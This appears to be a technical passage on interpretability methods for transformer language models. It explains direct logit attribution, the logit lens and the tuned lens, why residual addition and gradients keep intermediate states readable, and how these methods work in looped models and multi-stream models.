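The MLPs raised the forbidden word's logit in both cases, and attention lowered it slightly. Between the two outcomes, the MLP contribution differed by 2.7 and the attention contribution by only 0.4. Without the prohibition, the contributions were nearly identical for the same two groups. The model can avoid a word even after a net increase of 8.5 in its logit, because the logits of other words can rise even more.

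*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) further splits each attention head's contribution by source position to compare how much two parts of the input contribute to the next token.

Readouts of single heads can show that different heads handle different parts of a task. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) studied a transformer that solves Sudoku-like puzzles, in which no digit may occur twice in a row, column or box. Some heads use the placements in particular columns. If a digit is already in such a column, the head lowers that digit's logit for every cell in the column and slightly raises it in neighbouring columns. Other heads do the same for rows and boxes. To test this, the researchers replaced each head's output with its average and measured how the logits of illegal placements changed.

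In a general language model, a component's output can decode to words that the model doesn't go on to predict. *Decoding intermediate activations in llama-2-7b* found that the attention output of layer 24 in Llama 2 often decoded to countries. After "My favorite dish to eat is", it decoded to popular cuisines, such as Asian and Italian, but later layers ranked more general answers higher. After a sentence about pineapples, it decoded to Hawaii, which the model's continuation didn't mention.

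Direct logit attribution leaves out two kinds of influence. A component may change what later blocks write, but this effect is counted towards the later blocks. A component may also lengthen the state and so shrink all the logits, as the entropy neurons do, but the calculation excludes this effect because it holds the normalization divisor fixed.

### Decoding the weights

Because an MLP neuron always adds a multiple of the same column c_u, we can multiply this column by W_U and list the highest-scoring tokens without running the model on any text. Geva and colleagues did this in 2022 and found that a column's top tokens often belong together. A list may contain mostly prepositions, for example, or mostly countries. They also made GPT-2 medium less toxic by having an automatic classifier score the top 30 tokens of each column, then strengthening neurons whose lists scored low for toxicity.

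Belrose and colleagues tried a related edit, switching off the neurons whose lists were the most toxic. In OPT-125M, a small model from Meta, switching off 20 of these neurons reduced the share of toxic outputs from 50% to 43% and hardly changed perplexity. The edit had no significant effect in four other models, including GPT-2 medium.

Even a random vector can produce a list of tokens that seems to have a theme, so Belrose and colleagues compared the real weights of a small Pythia model (about 125 million parameters) to shuffled versions of the same matrices. They measured a list's coherence as the average pairwise cosine similarity between its tokens' embeddings, which they took from a separate encoder.

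The output columns of the MLPs scored 0.0796 on average, compared with 0.0688 after shuffling. The input vectors of the neurons scored 0.0864, compared with 0.0689. The real weights are more coherent than chance, but with averages this close to the baseline, many individual lists may be no better than lists from shuffled weights.

They also decoded the singular vectors of the heads' W_O W_V matrices, which give the main directions that a head reads and writes. Most were no more coherent than those of shuffled matrices, but a minority scored much higher, so a few well-chosen examples would make the method look much better than it is. The published averages for these matrices are hard to rely on because the same two values, 0.0745 and 0.1164, also appear for the query and key matrices, possibly through a copying error. Decoding the weights seemed to work poorly in preliminary experiments with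 larger models.

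## Why do intermediate states keep the coordinates that the unembedding expects?

The logit lens would fail on nostalgebraist's imaginary model, which makes the same predictions as GPT-2 but rotates its state at every layer. In many trained models, however, states at different depths share coordinates with one another and with W_U. Residual addition partly explains why the states share coordinates with one another, and the way training passes errors back through the blocks partly explains why they share them with W_U.

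### What a rotation would cost

Suppose the rotating model holds R_l h_l wherever the original model holds h_l, with a different rotation R_l at each depth. Its blocks can only add to the state, so block l has to output

```
R_{l+1} h_{l+1} - R_l h_l  =  (R_{l+1} - R_l) h_l  +  R_{l+1} F_l(h_l)
```

The second term is the original update in the new coordinates, with its length unchanged. The first term is needed only because the coordinates change. It subtracts the state in the old coordinates and adds it back in the new ones. If the change of coordinates turns the state through an angle θ, this term is 2 sin(θ/2) times as long as the state. For example, turning (1, 0) by 90 degrees into (0, 1) means adding (−1, 1), which has length 1.41. In 1,600 dimensions, a random rotation turns almost any given vector by close to 90 degrees, so the first term is about 1.4 times as long as the state.

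The overhead also takes up much of the block's MLP. If R is the change of coordinates from one depth to the next, the block has to add (R − I) times the state it receives. An MLP with GELU can compute this exactly, because GELU(z) − GELU(−z) = z, but it needs two neurons for each independent direction that R changes. In the largest GPT-2, a random rotation would change all 1,600 directions and so occupy 3,200 of the 6,400 neurons in each block.

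Pre-norm also makes it harder for a block to rotate the state. A block returns the same update for a state and for twice that state, but rotating the longer one requires an update twice as long. If one entry of the stream always had the same value, a block could compute the state's length from it, because normalisation would shrink that entry more as the state got longer. A block could also use a typical length, with some error. But an exact rotation is no longer a simple linear step.

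A network without residual addition would have no such bias toward keeping the same coordinates. Each layer of such a network replaces the state, so leaving it unchanged requires a weight matrix equal to the identity. The squared entries of that matrix sum to D, as do those of any rotation matrix. With residual addition, a block leaves the state unchanged when its weights are zero, so residual networks learn the identity very easily, as nostalgebraist pointed out. To rotate the state by R, the block's weight matrix must equal R − I, whose squared entries sum to about 2D for a random rotation.

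If the rotation is the same at every depth, R_{l+1} − R_l is zero and no extra computation is needed. Rotating W_U along with the states then leaves every readout unchanged, at intermediate layers as well as the last. Residual addition therefore makes it harder to switch coordinates partway through, but doesn't favour any particular set.

Turning the whole state by a large angle in one block takes a large update, but small updates over many blocks can add up to the same turn. An update only 3.5% as long as the state can turn it by 2 degrees, and 45 blocks that each do this in the same plane turn it by 90 degrees. A single block can also sharply turn a small part of the state. If the part that encodes the prediction is a tenth as long as the whole state, turning it by 90 degrees takes an update only 0.14 times the state's length. Residual addition therefore discourages sudden changes to the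 whole state but allows slow drift, which Belrose and colleagues measured in trained models. It can't by itself explain why intermediate states keep the coordinates that W_U reads.

### How W_U reaches every block during training

At each position, the loss is −ln p_v for the token v that actually came next. Write p for the vector of predicted probabilities and y for a vector with 1 at the correct token and 0 everywhere else. The derivative of the loss with respect to the logits is then p − y. With the gain of the final norm merged into W_U, the derivative with respect to h_L is

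```
grad_L = J_norm^T W_U^T (p - y)
```

where J_norm is the Jacobian of the final norm. W_U^T (p − y) is the average of all the token rows, weighted by their predicted probabilities, minus the row of the correct token. Training changes the model in the opposite direction, so it moves the final state towards the row of the correct token and away from the rows of the tokens that the model expected.

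In the small model with "Paris", "Rome" and "the", the final probabilities were 0.68, 0.16 and 0.16, so p − y is (−0.32, 0.16, 0.16). Passing this back through the norm gives grad_L = (−0.03, 0.11, 0.11), and training pushes the final state in the opposite direction, (0.03, −0.11, −0.11). This correction mostly lowers "Rome" and "the" instead of raising "Paris", because the state already points nearly along the row of "Paris" and the norm would discard any extra length.

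To find the derivative at an earlier depth, stack the states at all positions into one long vector, so that the formula covers attention too. With J_l for the Jacobian of F_l, the chain rule gives

```
grad_l = (I + J_l)^T (I + J_{l+1})^T ... (I + J_{L-1})^T grad_L
```

The identity matrices come from residual addition. Multiplying out the product for two blocks gives four terms:

```
grad_{L-2} = grad_L + J_{L-2}^T grad_L + J_{L-1}^T grad_L + J_{L-2}^T J_{L-1}^T grad_L
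```

The first term, grad_L, is the same at every depth, so through it the first block of a 48-block model receives the same combination of unembedding rows as the last block, in the same coordinates. Without residual addition, the identity matrices would be missing and only the product of all the Jacobians would remain. Each layer could then use its own coordinates, as long as the next layer learned to read them.

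An MLP neuron adds n_u c_u to the stream, so the derivative of the loss with respect to its column c_u is n_u times the gradient just after the block. Through the direct term of that gradient, each training step adds to c_u a multiple of the difference between the correct token's row and the average row, adjusted by the final norm. A neuron that is active mostly before names of countries would accumulate the rows of those names, even in an early block. This could explain why Geva and colleagues found related tokens when they decoded such columns.

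The formula is exact, but it doesn't imply that the direct term is the largest. With n blocks remaining, the product expands into 2^n terms, and all but the direct term pass through at least one later block. These other terms train a block to write whatever later blocks can use, which need not resemble any row of W_U. If the weights start out small, the Jacobians do too, so the direct term dominates early in training. Whether it keeps enough influence later in training depends on the model, so it is a conjecture that this formula explains why intermediate states are readable.

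W_U also adapts to the states. The derivative of the loss with respect to the row of token v is (p_v − y_v) x, where x is the normalised final state. Training therefore moves the row of "trumpet" towards the states that precede "trumpet". Those states contain the output of every block, so the row can pick up directions that early blocks already use. This adaptation happens early in training. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) examines a version of OLMo-1B, an open language model, with separate input and output matrices. After 20,000 steps, the rows of the output matrix had an average cosine of 0.56 with their starting values, compared with 0.87 for the input matrix.

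A position's state receives gradients from the losses at later positions as well as its own, because later positions read information from it through attention. In the largest GPT-2, the state of the first token can affect up to 1,023 later predictions. But the identity matrices link each position only to itself, so the gradients from later positions arrive only through the Jacobians of attention. These gradients train the state to hold content in directions that W_K and W_V read, whether or not W_U decodes those directions. The "plasma" example fits this account, since GPT-2 copied the word from a state that served mainly to predict something else.

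This second kind of training signal weakens towards the end of the model. The heads of the last block read h_{L−1}, and no head reads anything written after that. The last MLP's output therefore affects only the prediction at its own position, whereas an early block's output can also affect predictions at all later positions. This would help explain why the readouts are usually clearest in late layers.

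### Does each block improve the prediction?

The idea that residual networks refine an estimate step by step is older than the logit lens. *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (Greff and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a group of successive layers refines estimates of the same features instead of computing entirely new ones. *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues, 2017) gave a mathematical argument for this idea.

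Write loss(h) for the loss of a prediction read directly from the state h, as the logit lens does. The final loss is the loss at layer l plus the change that each later block makes. If the updates are small, a first-order approximation gives each change:

```
loss(h_L)  ≈  loss(h_l) + sum over j from l to L-1 of  F_j(h_j) · grad loss(h_j)
```

Each dot product is negative when the block's output points partly against the gradient, a direction that lowers the loss. Training minimises the left-hand side, so it encourages negative terms on the right. If every block lowered the loss of the direct readout, the lens's predictions would improve from layer to layer.

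The formula is less accurate for large updates, as the second block of the small model shows. At h_1, the readout gives "Paris" a probability of 0.38, a loss of 0.98. The block adds (2.0, −0.5, −0.5), and the formula predicts that the loss will fall by 1.41, which would make it negative. The loss actually falls by 0.59. The formula gets the sign right but predicts more than twice the actual fall, because the update is longer than the state. If the block added only a tenth of this vector, the predicted fall would be 0.14 and the actual fall 0.13.

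The argument also has a gap, even if the updates are small. Training minimises the sum, so it doesn't directly push every term to be negative. One block can make the readout worse while preparing something that a later block uses to make it much better. How often this happens has to be measured.

Jastrzębski and colleagues made the first measurements on ResNets, residual networks that classify images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, they computed the cosine between each block's output and the gradient. The cosine was consistently negative, most clearly in the higher blocks. They also attached the network's final classifier after each block of the last stage, the only part where the states have the right size for it. This was in effect a logit lens for images, three years before nostalgebraist's post. Accuracy rose very gradually from block to block.

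In two of the four networks, the first few blocks made updates up to twice as long as the state itself, while later updates were much smaller. The other two networks have extra layers between stages that change the size of the state, and their early blocks made less drastic changes. Jastrzębski and colleagues concluded that a network first has to build its representation, which later blocks then refine. In one network, each of the last five blocks mainly corrected the classification of images that were already close to the decision boundary.

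Belrose and colleagues repeated the cosine test on Pythia 6.9B, a language model with 32 layers, using about 16 million tokens. In every layer, the cosine was negative at least 95% of the time, but its size never exceeded 0.05. They had stacked the states of a whole text into one vector with 8,388,608 dimensions, so for comparison they drew 250 random vectors of the same dimension. Only 5% of the random pairs had a cosine below −0.0006, compared with virtually all of the pairs from the model.

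A cosine of −0.05 corresponds to an angle of about 93 degrees, with only 0.25% of the update's squared length along the gradient, and most updates have less. The cosines are regularly negative, which is good evidence that blocks tend to lower the loss. But they are also small, so nearly all of what the blocks write does something else to first order, such as storing content for later blocks or positions. Comparing the cosines with those of random vectors also makes them look more remarkable than they are, because real states and gradients vary mostly along a few directions. Unrelated pairs of them could therefore have much larger cosines than random vectors in eight million dimensions.

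The test also depends on which gradient one computes. The argument uses the gradient of the direct readout, which is consistent with the notation of both studies. If the gradient is backpropagated through all the later blocks, as in ordinary training, a negative cosine shows only that the later blocks can use the update, possibly in coordinates that W_U doesn't decode.

### Removing a layer

Deleting a block is a more direct test of whether neighbouring layers share coordinates. If block 10 rotated the state and block 11 worked only on the rotated version, deleting block 10 would ruin all the later computation.

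Belrose and colleagues replaced each layer of Pythia 6.9B in turn with the identity, so that the state passed through unchanged. Only the first layer was crucial; removing any other barely raised the perplexity. They note that Veit and colleagues found the same pattern in ResNets in 2016, and that image networks without residual connections failed after such deletions. This contrast supports the idea that residual addition keeps neighbouring layers compatible.

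Later studies mostly agree about the effect of skipping middle layers, but not late ones. Csordás and colleagues cite work by Lad and colleagues, which found that language models were sensitive to skipping early and late layers but not middle ones. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) skipped layers in transformers that make predictions from tables of data. Most layers were again dispensable, but most of the models were highly sensitive to skipping the first. These models don't predict words, so the pattern doesn't depend on language or on a large vocabulary.

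*Is One Layer Enough?* also found that skipping a layer sometimes made the intermediate prediction worse at first, but the following layers gradually corrected it. A small loss of final accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the skipped layer did little.

Deleting one layer out of 32 also doesn't prove that the middle states suit W_U. It tests only whether the layer's neighbours are compatible, which they can be even if the coordinates drift slowly. If the coordinates turned by 3 degrees per layer, removing block 10 would hardly affect block 11, but with 20 layers to go, the state would still be 60 degrees away from its final coordinates. Testing the match with W_U requires deleting all the remaining blocks at once, as the logit lens does.

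The importance of the first layer is consistent with the abrupt change in GPT-2's readouts after the first block. That block has to turn an embedding without any context into a state that later blocks can use.

### Weight decay

nostalgebraist suggested weight decay as a second reason for readable states. It penalises the sum of the squared weights, so it favours many small changes over one large one. If a single layer makes a change of size 1, the penalty is 1. If ten layers make a change of 0.1 each, it is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. The model would therefore tend to turn its input into its output bit by bit.

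Weight decay explains why states change smoothly between layers better than it explains why the unembedding can read them. A rotation of 2 degrees per layer is also smooth, and weight decay penalises it less than a sudden rotation of 90 degrees. The penalty discourages rotations that serve no purpose, because implementing R − I requires nonzero weights. But if a gradual change of coordinates helps the model, a small penalty may not prevent it.

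nostalgebraist had doubts too, because a bit-by-bit change doesn't fit the sudden drop of the input token in GPT-2's readouts. A possible way out was that the state keeps a token in the form of "the kind of word that comes after it". But each block has its own weights and would have to learn this translation separately, and the earliest readouts were often strange words like "Garland" instead of simple guesses about the next word. A controlled comparison would train the same model with and without weight decay and then apply the lens to both. Without one, the role of weight decay remains a conjecture.

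### Shared input and output embeddings

Because of its shared matrix, GPT-2's stream starts with a row of W_U, and one might suspect that this alone keeps the states in the right coordinates. If so, models with shared matrices should be readable and models with separate ones should not. Lopardo and colleagues report which models share, and we can compare this with the readouts:

| Model | Shares one matrix? | Direct readout of intermediate states |
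|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, largest version | Yes | Sensible words from much of the network |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | Yes | No interpretable predictions before layer 21 |
| Pythia | No | The right kind of word at about two-thirds of the depth, in the family stories |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | The same |
| OLMo 2 | No | The final token ranks first at 3 to 10% of positions in the middle, and at 30 to 50% near the end |

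The studies used different texts and measures, so we can't use the table to rank the models. But it shows that sharing a matrix between the embedding and unembedding is neither necessary nor sufficient for intermediate states to be readable. GPT-Neo shares its matrix, yet its intermediate states are hard to read. Pythia and Llama have separate matrices, and their states become readable well before the last layer.

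In models with separate input and output matrices, the two matrices are quite different. Lopardo and colleagues compared each token's row in the input matrix of OLMo-1B with its row in the output matrix. The average cosine was 0.012, which is almost perpendicular, and it was only 0.57 even after applying the best linear map from one matrix to the other. The stream of such a model doesn't start out pointing at its input token's row of W_U, but later states become readable, so the blocks must have written the readable part, as expected from the gradient argument.

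Sharing one matrix between the embedding and unembedding may even make the first states harder to read. Lopardo and colleagues compared two versions of OLMo-1B that have the same core architecture but use either shared or separate matrices. For each layer, they trained a correction to bring the readout as close as possible to the model's final prediction. At the input, the remaining KL divergence was about 9.2 bits with the shared matrix and 7.0 bits with separate ones. The gap persisted through the early layers and then gradually narrowed. The two versions also differed in their training data, so sharing may not explain the whole gap.

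Lopardo and colleagues explain this by arguing that the shared matrix serves mainly the output. After linear alignment, its rows had an average cosine of 0.72 with the output matrix of the version with separate matrices, but only 0.53 with the input matrix. Early in training, the gradients from the output were much larger than those from the input. Scaling up the input gradients made the shared matrix less biased towards the output, which supports the view that this imbalance helps cause the bias. So W_U shapes the embedding in a model with a shared matrix, but the first block must do more processing to use that embedding.

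### Training the intermediate states directly

If the gradient argument is right, strengthening the direct path should make the states easier to read. The simplest way is to apply W_U to a middle state during training and add a loss for its prediction. This adds a term of the form

```
J_norm(h_l)^T W_U^T (p_l - y)
```

to the gradient at h_l, where p_l is the prediction read from that state. The term doesn't pass through any later block. It makes readability part of the training objective, so a rotation that spoiled the readout would now raise the loss. Belrose and colleagues mention methods of this general type that let a model stop early when its prediction is already good enough. Since developers train these models for early predictions, their readability doesn't help explain GPT-2's.

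Stronger constraints can make what a model writes readable but uninformative. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) describes transformers whose parts each have a readable function. An earlier attempt in the same project forced the output of attention heads to line up with the vocabulary. The heads collapsed to writing the same vector in every context, which favoured common tokens. This lowered the loss a little, but the vector carried no information about the text. Oskin therefore constrains what each part detects and leaves what it writes free. In the middle of the resulting models, the plain readout is again illegible without a correction for each layer.

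### Models that reuse their blocks

Looped transformers apply the same blocks several times, which can train intermediate states indirectly. In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) studied small looped transformers with three blocks and a width of 256. One task was to start at an entity in a network of facts and follow a chain of relations to another entity. Training rewarded only the final answer, not the entities along the way.

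In the first of two designs, the number of loops equals the length of the input, and the model gives its answer at a special position at the end. Liang and colleagues applied the model's own readout at this position after every loop. It returned the intermediate entity with 100% accuracy, even on inputs of length 15, when the longest training inputs had length 12. They then replaced the state there with a state from another example. The model applied the original input's next relation to the other example's entity, which shows that it uses this state.

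Training probably encouraged this readability indirectly. On a short chain, the model stops after a few loops and W_U decodes the state. On a long chain, the same blocks have done much the same computation after that many loops. An intermediate state for one input therefore resembles the final state for another, so it is in a format that W_U can decode. An ordinary transformer always stops after the same block, so it lacks this overlap between intermediate and final states.

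In the second design, the number of loops doesn't depend on the length of the input, and each intermediate entity appears at the position of its own relation. The readout there gave the correct entity a peak probability of 0.95 to 1.00 for chains within the training range, and about 0.90 to 0.92 for the two steps beyond it. Training applied no loss at these positions. The entities are probably readable there because the same weights write an entity at every position, including the one where W_U reads the answer.

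*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a much less tidy pattern in Huginn-3.5B, a language model with 3.5 billion parameters. The model has two opening blocks, a loop of four blocks (R1 to R4), and two closing blocks before the unembedding. When the loop runs 16 times, a state passes through 68 blocks. Lu and colleagues gave the model short arithmetic problems such as (9 + 8) × 2 and asked for the answer without any working.

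The readout oscillated within every loop. After R1, R2 and R3, the top five tokens were mostly numbers, as expected. After R4, they were almost never numbers, and in one case included "inc", "unity" and "friendships". But when Lu and colleagues passed that same R4 state through the two closing blocks before reading it, the top five tokens were "6", "5", "1", "7" and "2". For R1 and R2, the closing blocks instead turned numbers into general words like "answer".

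Lu and colleagues suggest that R4's output is different because it has to suit both R1, which starts the next loop, and the first closing block. Training never connects R4 directly to W_U. Huginn shows that a trained transformer can move in and out of readable coordinates within a few blocks, and do so repeatedly. But Huginn answered only 19% of these sums correctly, so a stronger looped model might behave differently.

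Such oscillations are expected when a looped model's state follows the same closed path on every pass. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, found this in many looped models, where the state after each block of the loop settles at its own fixed point. The loss of a direct readout depends only on the state, so it must return to the same value after a full loop. If one block lowers the loss, another has to raise it, so the loss can't fall at every block once the state follows this path.

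Blocks that refine the same prediction can still do different work. Jastrzębski and colleagues had already found that naively reusing one block in place of several later ones in a ResNet made the states grow uncontrollably and led to overfitting, though existing techniques reduced the problem.

### Several residual streams

Hyper-connections, as used in DeepSeek-V4, replace plain addition with four streams and a matrix B that combines them. B mixes whole streams with one another and doesn't mix the D coordinates within a stream, so each coordinate keeps its place even though the identity path that the gradient argument relies on seems to be gone. For example, the 700th entry of a new stream is an average of the 700th entries of the old ones, plus whatever the block writes there. B therefore can't rotate a state in a way that would spoil the readout.

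Suppose the model ends by adding up the four streams with weights a and applying W_U to the normalised result. If we hold the mixing matrices fixed, the part of the gradient that bypasses the blocks is

```
gradient at stream i = (entry i of  B_l^T ... B_{L-1}^T a) × grad
```

where grad is the gradient at the combined vector. All four streams receive the same vector in the same coordinates, each multiplied by its own weight. The constraint on B lets these weights shift between streams but keeps their total the same. The direct influence of W_U on every block survives this change of design.

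The trained streams hold different content. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Zhao and colleagues found that the four streams start as identical copies of the embedding and separate quickly. From the second layer on, the average cosine similarity between two streams was about 0.40, and it rose again towards the output. Most attention and MLP layers read from and wrote to only about two streams, mainly streams 0 and 1 in the first half of the model and streams 2 and 3 in the second half. This pattern was clearest where the layers read their input.

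The mixing that matters in the first half of this model hardly needs to depend on the text. When Zhao and colleagues fixed each early B at its average over many tokens, perplexity rose by only 0.2%. With these fixed values, one could estimate in advance how much each early stream contributes directly to the final one.

Other models with hyper-connections mix even less. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) tested three designs with the same constraint on B and found that training brought the matrices close to the identity. The study treats this as a defect because the streams were supposed to exchange information. It would make a readout easier, though, because each stream would again be a plain running sum.

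The harder problem is choosing which stream to read. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, point out that most methods for interpreting transformers assume a single stream. They trained a model with 781 million parameters and four streams, then set streams 0 and 1 to zero. Restoring only stream 0 repaired 84% of the damage to the predictions on average, measured by KL divergence, while restoring only stream 1 repaired 59%. So the streams overlap a great deal but aren't interchangeable, and a readout of one stream can miss content that the others hold.

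*Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (2026) applied the logit lens to each stream separately in models that gained their extra streams during fine-tuning. It found limited evidence that one stream dominates, and the streams' importance varied from prompt to prompt. But these models had already learned their coordinates before fine-tuning, so applying the lens to each stream of a model trained with four streams from the start would better test the gradient argument.

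## When does the direct readout fail, and what does a trained correction repair?

The logit lens produced sensible words from GPT-2's intermediate states, but in 2021 nostalgebraist found that it produced few from GPT-Neo's. Including the model's last block in the readout, which then computes W_U norm(h_l + F_{L−1}(h_l)), helped only partly. In 2023, Belrose and colleagues tested this extended version on GPT-Neo-2.7B, which has 32 blocks, and found no interpretable predictions before layer 21.

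The direct readout failed differently on BLOOM and OPT-125M. In more than half their layers, the top token was often the input token instead of a plausible continuation. This would happen if a model used the same matrix for embedding and unembedding and its states kept much of the input embedding. A readable token can therefore be left over from the input rather than a prediction of the next token.

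Belrose and colleagues also measured a subtler failure, which they call bias. They averaged the model's final distribution over all positions in a large sample of text, did the same for the readout at each layer, and computed the KL divergence between the model's average and each layer's. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the divergence was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers, even with the last block kept. At 4 bits, the readout's average probability for a typical predicted token is about a sixteenth of the model's. The average predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B were only 0.0068 bits apart, despite the models' large difference in size.

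The logit lens's bias makes it hard to treat its readouts as a belief that the model updates layer by layer. Certain tokens predictably gain probability in the last layers, whatever the text. A rational agent that knew its belief in some outcome was about to rise would raise it at once.

But a readout can have a low bias and still be poor. A readout that ignored the state and always returned the model's average prediction would have zero bias. Evaluating a readout therefore also requires checking how well it predicts each token.

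### Newer models

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tested the logit lens on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, using prompts with a single correct next token, such as "Paris is the capital of" and "2 + 5 = ". The lens never ranked the correct token first in roughly the first 70 to 80% of the layers, and accuracy rose sharply in the last quarter. This measure is strict because it counts a sensible near miss as a failure, but the results agree with the low scores Lombardo and colleagues found for ordinary text in Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2.

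One of Billa's results may be a software artifact. In a small Qwen model, accuracy on the geography prompts fell to 0.002 at the last layer, which Billa attributes to a mismatch with the final norm. But at the last layer the logit lens is the model's own prediction by definition, so there is nothing to mismatch. Some software libraries return the last hidden state with the final norm already applied, and code that applies the norm again would distort the readout.

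*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) applied the logit lens to 50 models and compared the readouts of adjacent layers. The median KL divergence was 3.0 bits per byte of text, with a standard deviation of 13. For final predictions, the median was 2.2 between models of different types and 0.40 between a fine-tuned model and its base model. So a single block typically changed the readout more than switching to another type of model changed the final prediction. Removing one middle block usually does little damage to a model, so much of this change probably comes from the readout itself.

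### Three ways to distort a dot product

Write rest_l for the sum of all the updates after layer l. Before normalisation, the final score of the token with row w_v is

```
w_v · h_L = w_v · h_l + w_v · rest_l
```

The logit lens drops the last term, **rest_l**. Belrose and colleagues point out that this is somewhat arbitrary, because the term need not be zero on average. If later blocks add roughly the same vector in every context, the model can come to rely on it as a constant. Suppose the tokens are "Paris", "Rome" and "the", W_U is the identity, and later blocks add (0, 0, 2) on average. The lens reads the state (1.2, 0.4, 0) as "Paris", but adding the average update gives (1.2, 0.4, 2), which reads as "the". Omitting that update lowers the score of "the" by 2 for every text, which biases the lens against that token.

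The second problem is that a few entries of the state can be much larger, or vary much more, than the rest. Suppose a state has 1,600 entries, one equal to 100 and the others of size 1. After RMSNorm, the large entry is about 37 and the others about 0.37. For a random token row of length 1, the large entry typically contributes 0.93 to the logit, and the other 1,599 together contribute 0.37. The readout then ranks tokens mostly by a single column of W_U. This doesn't harm the model's own prediction if a later block removes the large entry, or if training has fitted W_U to it. But the logit lens skips the later blocks, and W_U was trained on final states, so an entry that is unusually large at an intermediate layer can distort the readout there.

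The third is representational drift. Suppose a state at layer l favours "Paris" over "Rome" through a component of length a along some direction u. This contributes to the difference between the two logits, before normalisation, by

```
a |w_Paris - w_Rome| cos(angle between u and w_Paris - w_Rome)
```

If u is 60 degrees away from the direction that W_U decodes, the readout shows half the preference. At 90 degrees it shows none, and at 120 degrees it favours "Rome". Other content can also lie along the decoded direction, so the readout may show a preference unrelated to the cities.

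To look for drift, Belrose and colleagues computed the covariance matrix of the hidden states at each layer of Pythia 12B. This D × D matrix records how much each entry of the state varies and how the entries vary together. They compared layers by flattening each matrix into one long vector and taking the cosine between the vectors. Two very large dimensions appeared at layer 4 and dominated the comparison. After they removed these dimensions, the similarity fell smoothly as the layers got further apart. The covariance often changed sharply at the final layer, which is the only layer W_U was trained to read.

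Covariance is an indirect sign of drift. If the states varied equally in all directions, rotating them would leave the covariance unchanged but ruin the readout. The covariance can also change when one kind of content gets stronger but keeps its direction. A more direct test is whether a correction fitted to one layer works on another.

### Building the tuned lens

The first problem suggests adding a constant vector b_l to the state before reading it. Large dimensions and drift also call for a D × D matrix A_l, which can shrink individual entries and turn one direction into another. Together they give the tuned lens:

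```
q_l = softmax(W_U norm(A_l h_l + b_l))
```

Each layer has its own A_l and b_l, which Belrose and colleagues call a translator. With A_l equal to the identity and b_l equal to zero, the formula is the logit lens. Training adjusts only the translators, to minimise the average of

```
KL(p || q_l)
```

where p is the model's final distribution at the same position. The model, including W_U, stays frozen. The target is the model's prediction and not the token that actually came next, so the lens gains nothing by being right where the model is wrong.

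In the small model with "Paris", "Rome" and "the", the state after "The capital of France is" went from (1.2, 1.0, 1.0) after the first block to (3.2, 0.5, 0.5) after the second. Suppose that for "The capital of Italy is" it goes from (1.0, 1.2, 1.0) to (0.5, 3.2, 0.5). The average change is (0.75, 0.75, −0.5). Using this as the translator's b_1 raises both cities and lowers "the", but it can't separate the cities, because b_1 is the same for every text. If the matrix A_1 also multiplies the difference between the first two entries by 13.5 and changes nothing else, the translator reproduces both final states exactly. For the France prompt, the tuned lens then gives "Paris" a probability of 0.88 after the first block, where the logit lens gave 0.38.

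In this example, the state after the first block distinguishes the two cities, but only weakly. The lens's answer is therefore based on information already in the state, but its confidence comes from A_1.

Belrose and colleagues initialized each translator to the identity and trained it for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, about 66 million in total. They used stochastic gradient descent with momentum and a weight decay of 0.001. Where possible, they used text that the model's developers had held out from training. Training a full set of translators took less than an hour on a machine with eight GPUs. They designed the method for pre-norm models, so they left out OPT-350M, which is post-norm.

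The tuned lens had much lower bias than the logit lens, and its predictions had lower perplexity at every layer of the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B. Its perplexity also varied less between separately trained models. In BLOOM 560M, it beat the logit lens whether or not the readout included the model's last block. Its perplexity tended to fall smoothly from layer to layer, without the long stretch of unreadable layers that the logit lens shows in GPT-Neo.

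The alternative is to train a new unembedding for each layer. For the largest GPT-2, each one would have about 80 million parameters, compared with 2.6 million for a translator. New unembeddings also needed more training and often ended with worse perplexity.

### How much correction is necessary?

The number of entries in A_l grows with the square of the width. A full set of translators for Qwen3.8 27B would have about 1.7 billion parameters. On two GPUs, Lombardo and colleagues needed a few hours to train translators for models with a billion parameters and about four days for those with 32 billion. They used the original code but a longer training run.

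Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, reduced the cost by restricting the matrix to

```
A_l = I + P_l Q_l
```

where P_l has r columns and Q_l has r rows, so the correction can only act on r directions of the state. They trained such lenses for 1,000 steps on GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, and compared them with an unrestricted lens:

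| Lens | Size of the matrices, relative to the full lens | Mean KL from the final output | Same top token as the full lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 100% | 0.543 | 100% |
| r = 8 | 2.1% | 0.799 | 57.0% |
| r = 64 | 16.7% | 0.600 | 70.3% |
| r = 384 | 100% | 0.539 | 79.3% |

With r = 64, the lens predicts the final output nearly as well as the full lens does. The same method let Pettyjohn and colleagues train 482 lenses for Llama 3.3 70B, covering the outputs of attention layers and MLPs as well as the residual stream. Belrose and colleagues had trained lenses for models with up to 20 billion parameters, and Lombardo and colleagues for models with up to 32 billion.

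The full lens doesn't support the idea that the mismatch with W_U involves only a few directions. The best approximation to its correction with r = 64 retained only 59% of the sum of squared entries, and using it in place of the full correction raised the KL divergence at the final layer by 54%. Yet a lens trained with r = 64 from the start came within 7% of the full lens's KL divergence. Very different matrices can therefore give similar predictions, because they need to agree only on the states that the model produces, and even there their outputs can differ in ways that have little effect after the final norm and W_U.

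This weakens any reading of A_l as the true change of coordinates between layer l and the final layer. Lombardo and colleagues used the main directions of their trained matrices to locate the predictive information in the state. They trained all their lenses the same way, so comparisons between layers may still hold, but a different training method could select other directions.

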